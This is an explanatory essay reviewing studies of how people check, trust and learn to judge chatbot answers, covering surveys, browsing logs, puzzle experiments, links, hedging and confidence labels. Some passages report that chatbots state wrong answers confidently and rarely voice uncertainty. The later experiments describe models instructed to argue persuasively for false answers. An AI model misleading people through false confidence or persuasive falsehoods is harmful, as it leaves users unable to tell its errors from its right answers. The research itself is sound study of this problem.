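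The 28.7% figure may overstate how often users check answers, because it excludes every answer after which the user closed the chat and counts "Are you sure?" as a check, although that only sends the question back to the same model. It also misses anything the user looked up elsewhere, which could make it too low. A language model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it labelled as checking or disputing, but nobody measured how many such replies it missed.

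Conversations also varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant replies, users questioned the chatbot in more than 70% of replies. Such conversations were nearly three times as common when people had started by asking for technical help as when they wanted help with writing, perhaps because broken code gives people an obvious reason to complain.

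*The Decision to Verify* provides the most direct record of whether people check a chatbot's answers. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, with the chatbot's answer already on the screen. They could visit any website, and a browser extension recorded which ones they visited. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Their prior opinions of chatbots influenced how often they checked more than any feature of the answers did.

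Users may also scrutinise work less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week. When Claude produced an output such as a document or code, users gave more detailed instructions, but they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Anthropic notes that they may have tested the work outside the chat.

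### Why the surveys and records differ

The low click rate doesn't prove that survey respondents were lying, because the surveys count people who sometimes check AI answers, while the logs count how many answers get checked. If everyone read 50 answers a week and checked two, they could all truthfully say that they sometimes check, yet a complete log would show that 96% of answers went unchecked.

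People probably exaggerate somewhat how often they check chatbots' answers. Most users think checking is their job, so it's embarrassing to admit they don't do it. They can also remember a ten-minute check more easily than the dozens of answers they accepted in seconds. None of these surveys compared people's claims with records of their behaviour, so we can't tell how much people exaggerate.

### Experiments with wrong answers

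Browsing records don't show whether the answers people accepted were wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) decided in advance when the AI would be wrong, and they used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

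In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried seven puzzles in a laboratory. A third of them worked alone. The others could consult the chatbot GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, and to explain each answer briefly.

| | No AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles people answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
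| Puzzles on which people consulted the AI | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Share of consultations in which they followed it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

People who consulted an AI and got a wrong answer followed it four times out of five. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps control of the reasoning.

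The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without the AI. Access to a wrong AI lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and people consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. Assuming the AI affected answers only when people consulted it, they lost about 27 correct answers per 100 consultations. So in roughly a third of the cases where they followed the wrong AI, they would otherwise have been right.

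For the same reason, relying on the AI may have been reasonable. With an AI that was wrong about half the time, people solved 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% without one, and they had good reason to expect ChatGPT to be right more often than that. Their main weakness was in telling right answers from wrong ones, since they followed wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. They were also overconfident. People with access to the AI were 77% confident in their answers, compared with 65% for people without it, and their confidence did not fall noticeably when more of the AI's answers were wrong.

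A second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer, but they were no more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong (72%, compared with 75% for people without a time limit). Being rushed doesn't seem to be the main reason people follow wrong answers, at least on puzzles this short.

In the third experiment, some participants got 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed right answers slightly more often. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment changed the reward and the feedback together, so it can't show which one helped.

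According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who receive AI advice are less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy.

In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw cautions that the puzzles are not "a complete map of AI use in the wild". The results also can't show what people were thinking, so someone who worked through a puzzle, reached the tempting answer and then saw the AI agree still counts as having surrendered.

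### Automation bias, effort and low stakes

Long before chatbots, psychologists described automation bias, a similar tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own attention and judgment. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine hasn't flagged it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a machine's wrong advice. The crew of the drifting *Royal Majesty* made an error of omission, while the lawyers who cited cases a chatbot had invented made errors of commission.

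Workers' own accounts suggest more specific causes than automation bias, which describes the behaviour better than it explains it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. Critical thinking could include refining a prompt or fixing the tone of an email, as well as checking facts.

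The more confident workers were that AI could do a particular task, the less often they reported thinking critically about it. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale roughly halved the odds, which would lower a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking to about 43%. Workers reported more critical thinking when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task or to judge the AI's output.

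General trust in generative AI made no detectable difference to how much people said they checked its work, once the analysis accounted for their confidence in AI's ability to do the particular task. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is unreliable may therefore still accept its summary of a meeting without checking it, because they think it can handle that task. The survey relied on self-reports, so it can't show that confidence caused people to check less.

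When asked why they hadn't thought critically, 83 of the 319 workers mentioned trusting or relying on AI, 55 said the task was trivial, and 44 said they lacked time. One sales representative wrote of having to "reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job". Another 58 described trouble inspecting the answers, often because they didn't know enough about the subject, so the people who most need a chatbot's help are often the least able to check its answers.

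F-Secure similarly found that the most common reason for not checking an answer was having no reliable source to check it against (37.5%), ahead of the answer already seeming good enough (34.4%) and checking taking too long (19.2%). The company concludes that effort isn't the main constraint, but finding a source is often the hardest part of checking. In the logs studied by Biswas and Lin, between a fifth and a third of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address, so most of those appeals came without a link.

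### When a check is worth making

Skipping a check can be perfectly sensible. Suppose that a check always catches an error. It then pays when

chance of error × cost of acting on the error > cost of checking.

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and checking one takes two minutes. If a wrong answer would waste 10 minutes, skipping the check loses half a minute on average, so the check isn't worth making. It becomes worthwhile when a wrong answer would waste more than 40 minutes. At 100 minutes, for example, skipping the check loses five minutes on average.

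By this rule, even a firm sceptic should leave many answers unchecked. Someone who thinks one answer in five is wrong should skip a two-minute check whenever a mistake would waste less than 10 minutes. Many everyday questions, such as what to cook with leftover rice, meet that condition.

The rule has an awkward consequence when models improve. Suppose a user asks 100 questions, a mistake on any of them would waste 30 minutes, and a check takes two:

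| | 20% of answers wrong | 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss from skipping one check | 6 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Is a check worthwhile? | Yes | No |
| Wrong answers the user receives | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong answers the user acts on | 0 | 5 |
| Total time lost to checks and mistakes | 200 minutes | 150 minutes |

The model makes a quarter as many errors, but the user now acts on five of them instead of none. Even so, the user loses 50 fewer minutes overall.

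This is an extreme case, because real questions vary in their stakes. Suppose instead that a mistake would waste less than 10 minutes on half of the questions, 10 to 40 minutes on 30%, and more than 40 minutes on 20%. The user checks half of the weaker model's answers, so 10 of its 20 errors get through. The user checks only a fifth of the better model's answers, so four of its five errors get through. Fewer errors get through in total, but the chance that any given error gets through rises from 50% to 80%.

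The findings of Lee and colleagues fit this pattern, since workers reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI. But the researchers surveyed each person only once, so their findings can't show that people check less as models improve.

The person who skips the check often isn't the one harmed by the mistake. If a lawyer skips a two-minute check, the client may lose the case. In the same survey, 11 workers said that critical thinking wasn't part of their job, and one who wrote marketing copy left verification to colleagues, which works only if the colleagues do it.

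Checks can also miss errors. If a two-minute check catches only half of them, the break-even loss in the 5% example doubles to 80 minutes. Users then have reason to check less often, even though the answers are just as likely to be wrong.

Users also have to guess how likely an answer is to be wrong. A model that is wrong 5% of the time overall may be wrong 25% of the time on obscure case law. At the 25% rate, a two-minute check that catches every error saves time on average if a mistake would waste more than eight minutes. A user who assumed the overall 5% rate would check only if a mistake would waste more than 40 minutes, and so would skip many worthwhile checks.

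Less checking doesn't always lead to worse decisions. *The Decision to Verify* cites an experiment in which people using ChatGPT to choose between options visited fewer outside websites than people using Google, but chose about as well. It also cites an experiment in which people answering medical questions with AI checked less and got more of them wrong.

### Contradiction or selective use?

People can have little trust in chatbots and still use them heavily if they choose carefully which answers to rely on. Someone who trusts AI "some of the time" believes some of its answers. Many people also find chatbots useful. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about three in ten adults said chatbots help keep them informed, and only 5% said chatbots hurt.

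Doubt does seem to affect what people do. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with less trust in AI consulted it less, and when they did consult it, they were less likely to follow its wrong answers. The odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for people whose trust was one standard deviation higher.

General doubt about chatbots may not help users much with a particular answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes used its diagnostic advice no differently from those who didn't. In another study, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general without significantly reducing the influence of specific falsehoods. Knowing that chatbots make mistakes doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. In an F-Secure survey, 47.3% of chatbot users said they don't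 question an answer further if it sounds right.

Many people aren't very selective either. In the same survey, 64% of users said they used chatbots for many kinds of tasks. Of these, 41.4% rarely or never checked the answers, compared with 25.8% of people who used chatbots only for certain kinds of tasks or for simple ones. Wide use may make people careless, or careless people may use chatbots more widely. A quarter of users had followed AI advice on a major decision, though the published results don't show how many of them checked it first.

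People who distrust AI but make important decisions based on its answers without checking them may be fairly rare. In the survey by Clear Spark Digital, about 9% of respondents had made a decision using AI while rarely or never verifying its information. Of that group, 90% trusted AI search results at least as much as Google's, compared with about 68% of all respondents. Some may have little trust in both AI and Google, but most of the people who act on unchecked answers don't seem to be the ones who doubt AI most.

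## Which features of an answer make people believe it?

People tend to find a chatbot's answer more convincing when it is longer, includes an explanation or comes with links. In experiments, longer explanations did not help people judge whether an answer was right, but links to accurate pages did. Hesitant wording also helped when it appeared mostly on answers the model was likely to get wrong.

A feature helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it affects their belief in each differently. If it leads them to accept ten more of every 100 right answers and ten more of every 100 wrong ones, they trust the chatbot more but are no better at spotting its errors.

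### How much readers can tell from an ordinary answer

The probabilities that a language model computes contain some information about whether its answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much of that information reaches readers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They showed each of 301 people in the United States a model's answers to 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, while a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Using only the text, participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

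The researchers also measured each model's own confidence. For the exam questions, they used the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

They then scored both the readers and the models in two ways:

- **Calibration error** is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Suppose a reader gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 60% of them are. The reader gives another 40 answers a 60% chance, and half of them are right. The gaps are 30 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22 points.
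- **AUC** (short for "area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between their AUCs. With ordinary explanations, the results were:

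| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's calibration error (points) | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Readers' calibration error (points) | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Model's AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers' AUC | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the exam questions, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

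Readers were also overconfident about the exam answers, but the choice of questions may explain part of this. To cover every level of model confidence, the researchers included unusually many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o got 85% of a large sample of trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who expected 85% would have been about right on ordinary trivia but far too confident in the experiment. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because AUC doesn't depend on a reader's overall estimate of the model's accuracy.

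### Length and fluency

Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of length by having the models present the same answers in three versions. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The third version, about nine words long, stated only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

Longer explanations made readers more confident that an answer was right, but did not seem to make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC, a measure of that ability on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

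These participants mostly lacked the knowledge to evaluate the explanations, and the researchers told those judging trivia answers not to look anything up. A pharmacist reading a long explanation of a drug dose might well spot a mistake that would not have been visible in a one-line answer. A longer answer also contains more claims that a reader could check.

Fluency probably makes answers more believable too, though none of these experiments varied it separately. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues argue in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) that people who lack time or expertise fall back on superficial cues such as fluency. But nearly everything a modern chatbot writes is fluent, so fluency may raise trust in chatbots generally but can't help anyone choose between their answers.

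### Explanations and contradictions

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Participants saw a response from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time, and then gave their own answer. Some responses contained only Theta's answer, while others added an explanation, three links, or both. Participants never learned which answers were right.

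| Share of Theta's answers that participants accepted | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong answers | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones in the first column because the researchers deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The wrong answer often seemed more plausible, so the useful comparisons are between columns.

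Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by about 5. The difference between the two increases was not statistically clear, so explanations mainly made people agree with Theta more often.

Some explanations, however, contained a clue that the answer was wrong. Asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then said Brazil had about 213 million of the continent's roughly 430 million people, or about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way, and none of the explanations for right answers did. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one.

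So seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. The 13-point difference may not hold for contradictions in general, because it comes from only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. This clue will also become less useful if better models contradict themselves less often.

Asking a chatbot to elaborate may make people more confident in the answers they already have. In a smaller study reported in the same paper, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions, then tried again with follow-up requests, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation. Their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in 8, but they changed their answer in only 3.

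### Links and references

In the Theta experiment, links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of cases. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link still stuck with the wrong answer 63% of the time, but they gave the right answer more often than those who did not (37% versus 24%). More careful people may have been more likely to click, so reading the source may not explain the whole difference.

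These links were unusually good, since Kim and colleagues had checked that they led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested what happens when some links are bad. In March and April 2024 they showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI-generated answers to nine searches, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The sample broadly resembled the adult population but underrepresented people over 65. Participants rated each answer for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and the researchers combined these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

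| What the researchers changed | Effect on trust score |
|---|---|
| Added reference links | +0.09 |
| Made one link broken or irrelevant, instead of all links valid | −0.02 (within chance) |
| Coloured the text to show how well search results supported it | −0.16 |
| Explained how AI search works | −0.01 (within chance) |
| Showed that few users found the answer helpful, instead of most | −0.21 |

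The effects are small. A rise of 0.09 is equivalent to one participant in 11 raising their score by one point. The links changed trust less than the share of users who supposedly found an answer helpful, even though that share was a random number.

Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid. Participants didn't seem to notice the invalid links, but the researchers replaced only one link per answer, and an answer with only invalid links might have been trusted less. The text was also the same whether or not the link was valid, so people who missed the invalid link weren't necessarily believing anything false.

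The experiment didn't compare trust in right and wrong answers, so it didn't test whether people could tell them apart. Two of Google's nine answers contained mistakes. One, on fighting inflation, included tax cuts and higher government spending, which are remedies for deflation.

Together, the two studies suggest that links make answers more believable whether or not anyone opens them, but help people catch errors only if the linked page is accurate and someone compares it with the answer. Someone who assumes an answer is well researched because it lists links is worse off if the model invented those links.

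The best format also depends on how accurate the model is. With Theta right half the time, people answered correctly 53% of the time when they saw only links and 52% when they also saw an explanation. If a model were right 90% of the time, and people accepted the same shares of its right and wrong answers as they did of Theta's, these figures would be 69% and 74%. On that assumption, adding the explanation would help once the model was right more than about 57% of the time, because people would gain more from accepting extra right answers than they would lose from accepting extra wrong ones. A company could therefore improve its users' overall accuracy with a feature that makes them worse at catching errors.

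### Questions before the answer

Chatbots increasingly ask users about their preferences before making a recommendation. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied how these questions affect what people do with the recommendation. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip, each with a list of requirements. Half the participants first answered two questions from the assistant. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke one requirement.

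People who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable because the assistant had tailored its recommendations to their preferences, but that didn't justify overlooking a broken requirement.

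Their general trust in the assistant didn't change, so a survey question about trust would not have shown the effect. Careful reading may not have been enough to catch other kinds of errors either. In a pilot study with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement, but only one noticed a factual error that contradicted the assistant's source.

### Confident and hesitant wording

Readers pay attention to how sure an answer sounds. When Steyvers and colleagues had three models begin their answers with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", readers' confidence in the answers fell in that order for all three.

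A chatbot's usual wording is a poor guide to its accuracy. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that publicly available models rarely expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. Researchers could get the models to state their confidence, but on average, 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Those models are now old, so the figure should not be applied to current ones.

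Models may sound confident partly because of the people who help train them. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Zhou and colleagues found that these people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely text to follow is an explanation that supports it, whether or not the answer is right.

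They also estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the ratings where it did, for example where the model had low confidence and its explanation began with "I am not sure". Readers' AUC was then 0.69 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and 0.65 for PaLM 2, compared with 0.59–0.60 for ordinary explanations. Readers' calibration also improved.

This was a simulation, and the researchers chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC across all the boundaries they tried was 0.65, which is lower than 0.69 but still better than the result for ordinary explanations.

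Knowing which answers were doubtful did not help people answer more exam questions correctly, because they had no better answers of their own. When participants in these experiments overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

Hesitant wording did improve people's answers in an earlier experiment on medical questions. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 participants questions to answer with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine began its response with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Their own answers were more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that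 could have been due to chance, so a result for one phrase may not apply to another.

### What a useful uncertainty signal requires

An uncertainty signal works only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy, the wording conveys that confidence, and the reader interprets the wording as intended.

Current methods only partly meet the first condition. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Even when the signal is well calibrated, acting on it can mean losing many correct answers. In one of the paper's examples, a model that withheld its least certain answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also have to withhold more than half of its correct ones.

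The second condition often fails in practice. For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. A reader in Scotland who needed to know where a rule applied would have had no sign that this caveat was missing.

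Readers can also misunderstand a clear signal. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, about confidence labels. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it meant how much of the answer was accurate, or how much came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

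Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is, but the difference affects how many errors a reader should expect. If 80% means the chance that the whole answer is right, a reader should expect one such answer in five to be wrong. If it means that 80% of the answer's content is accurate, nearly every long answer with that label will contain a mistake.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Labels, percentages and source information had small effects on how people saw the chatbot, and people were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Someone who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs an estimate, so this isn't a failure of the indicators. But it does suggest that a label won't protect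 a chatbot's reputation for long if its answers turn out to be wrong.

### Why a fixed warning can't identify errors

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is true, but it is the same on every answer.

If the standard warning lowered an overconfident reader's confidence in every answer by 10 points, the reader would become better calibrated. But they would still rank the answers in the same order, from most to least believable, so their AUC would not change. This fits the finding that medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice no differently when they saw the warning.

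A fixed notice could still help if it led people to check answers more often. A notice that appeared only on answers about recent events, or only when the model found conflicting sources, would be more useful, because people would also know which answers to check.

### When hedging makes people reject correct answers

Even a good signal of uncertainty will sometimes make people doubt correct answers. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

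Li and Aral's coloured highlighting may have had a similar effect. Green marked statements that search results supported, and orange marked statements that they contradicted or didn't cover. Trust was 0.34 points lower when answers had only orange highlighting than when they had both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the orange-only version accounts for nearly all of the overall fall in trust, although Li and Aral report that both versions reduced it. Some of that fall may have been deserved, since the orange statements had conflicting evidence online.

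To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. It hedges on 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. As a signal of error, this hedging has an AUC of 0.75, about the same as the models' own confidence in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Yet most of the hedged answers, 9 out of 15, are right.

A reader who rejects all 15 hedged answers avoids six errors but loses nine correct answers. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Without the hedges, accepting a wrong answer would have to do more than nine times as much harm to justify rejecting answers, so the hedges are still useful. They are even more useful to a reader who can check answers, because checking the 15 hedged ones catches six of the ten errors, while checking 15 at random catches 1.5 on average.

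Hedges also become less informative as models improve, unless the models get better at recognising their own errors. If only 4 of the 100 answers were wrong and the model hedged on the same proportions of right and wrong answers as before, four out of five hedged answers would be right. Readers might start to ignore the hedges, even though a hedged answer would still be about five times as likely to be wrong as the average answer.

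## Can users learn which answers to rely on?

People can learn how far to trust a chatbot if they soon find out which of its answers were right. Learning which kinds of answer to trust is harder, because the errors have to follow a lasting pattern that users can see. Chatbot errors seldom follow such a pattern, and few users check enough answers to notice anything but large differences in accuracy.

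### Five conversations with an adviser

In four experiments published in November 2026, Jones and colleagues found that people need feedback to judge a chatbot. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half as big as it is on day 10. The answer is day 9, though it is tempting to say day 5. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each conversation.

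In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model with hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations it was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

| Fifth question | Did participants learn the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
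|---|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One they were sure about, and right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| One they were sure about, and right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce the adviser's influence (the gap between 48% and 38% is within the range of chance). With feedback, the adviser's record mattered a great deal, although 61% of the students in the first experiment still switched to the answer of an adviser they had just seen fail four times. The students were so unsure of their own answers that the researchers would have expected about 40% to switch by chance.

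In the third experiment, everyone who switched on the fifth question gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, whatever the adviser's record. Feedback cut the share misled by the always-wrong adviser from 48% to 21%, but it raised the share misled by the previously reliable adviser from 38% to 67%. Participants had learned how much to trust each adviser, but not when to trust it. They could hardly have predicted where the previously reliable adviser would fail, because it had been right on all four earlier questions.

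Even without feedback, people caught some of the false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, people who got no feedback and disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. But those who had resisted several false claims were no more wary of the adviser on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

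People's stated opinions matched the adviser's record better than their behaviour did. Students in the first experiment rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and the always-right one's at 4.1. In the second experiment, students without feedback thought the always-wrong adviser had made more mistakes than the always-right one, but followed both equally often.

The third experiment also included students who saw only a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer. On the fifth question, hints persuaded 17% of people, while conversations persuaded 42%. But feedback worked in much the same way for both. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. So people may have been learning how often a source was right, without needing any rapport with the chatbot.

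### Advice from other people

In the fourth experiment, some advisers were other participants, whom the researchers had also told to argue for an assigned answer. The language model was now GPT-5, and everyone making decisions received feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. The difference was already present in the first conversation, where GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with and human advisers persuaded 50%.

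A good record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped human advisers. On the fifth question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The human advisers were strangers who often knew little about the subject, so the result doesn't mean that people trust a chatbot more than a doctor or a well-informed friend. In about half of the conversations, the advisers had to argue against their own answer. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One explained that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". Someone who learns that this adviser was right may reasonably think it was luck.

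GPT-5's skill at persuasion made it harder for people to tell when it was wrong. Human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they argued for the truth but only 33% when they argued for a falsehood, so their weak arguments helped people spot the falsehoods. GPT-5 persuaded 78% when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How well the results apply to real chatbots

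Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find hard and feel unsure about, and they paid nothing extra for correct answers. All five conversations took place in one sitting. The models were also instructed to persuade, whereas a chatbot that gets something wrong by accident may defend its answer less skilfully or back down when the user objects. Even with that instruction, GPT-4.5, which played the adviser in the first three experiments, conceded in more than half of the conversations in which it had to argue that the sourdough starter would be half-grown on day 5.

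Real chatbots are also right far more often than the bad advisers were, so a regular user is more like the people whose adviser had been right four times. The main danger is that users will trust a chatbot because of its good record and miss an occasional error.

The experiments made learning easy by using advisers that were always right or always wrong, which people can tell apart after only a few answers. Real chatbots differ much less in accuracy.

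### How many answers a user would have to check

Suppose a user picks 60 of a chatbot's answers at random, checks them thoroughly and finds no errors. If 5% of the chatbot's answers were wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of all 60 being correct would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. That is slightly below the usual statistical cutoff of 5%, so the user can just about rule out an error rate of 5%, but a rate of 4% remains quite possible. When a user finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of checked answers gives roughly the highest error rate that can't be ruled out.

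Telling an error rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 180 checked answers. The user could check 180 answers and conclude that the rate is below 10% if no more than 11 are wrong. A chatbot with a 10% error rate would pass this test by luck about 5% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate would pass it about 80% of the time. The standard formula for the number of answers, *n*, is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 183

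where 1.645 sets the 5% risk of a false pass and 0.84 sets the 80% chance of a true one. The same standards give these requirements for other questions:

| What the user wants to find out | Checked answers needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the error rate is below 20%, when it is really 5% | About 30 |
| Whether the error rate is below 10%, when it is really 5% | About 180 |
| Whether a new version has cut the error rate from 10% to 5% | About 340 from each version |

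A user who checks five answers a week would need about eight months to check 180, and the model may well have changed by then. To notice that an update had halved the error rate, that user would need more than a year with each version. People who say chatbots seem about as reliable as last year may therefore be reporting their own experience accurately.

Learning how reliable a chatbot is on each topic takes even longer. If the 60 checked answers are split equally among six topics, each topic gets ten, and ten correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

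These figures assume that the user checks answers properly. Someone who only reads 60 answers and sees nothing wrong has learned much less. If they would notice only a quarter of the errors, the chatbot's error rate could be nearly 20% even if all 60 answers seemed right. A user who checks only suspicious answers can also be misled, because those answers are probably wrong more often than the chatbot's answers overall.

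### Why one good answer says little about the next

People usually generalise from a few answers rather than count errors like this. That works fairly well for judging other people, because human skills tend to come in a familiar order. For example, someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise about language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature and logic puzzles.

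For most pairs of questions picked at random, seeing the chatbot's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. When their estimates did change, they followed patterns that a fairly simple language model could learn to predict. According to its predictions, a wrong answer was more likely to change someone's estimate than a right one (46% against 32%). People also took difficulty into account. A correct answer to an easy question about colour did little to convince them that the chatbot could handle advanced chemistry, but a wrong answer made them doubt that it could.

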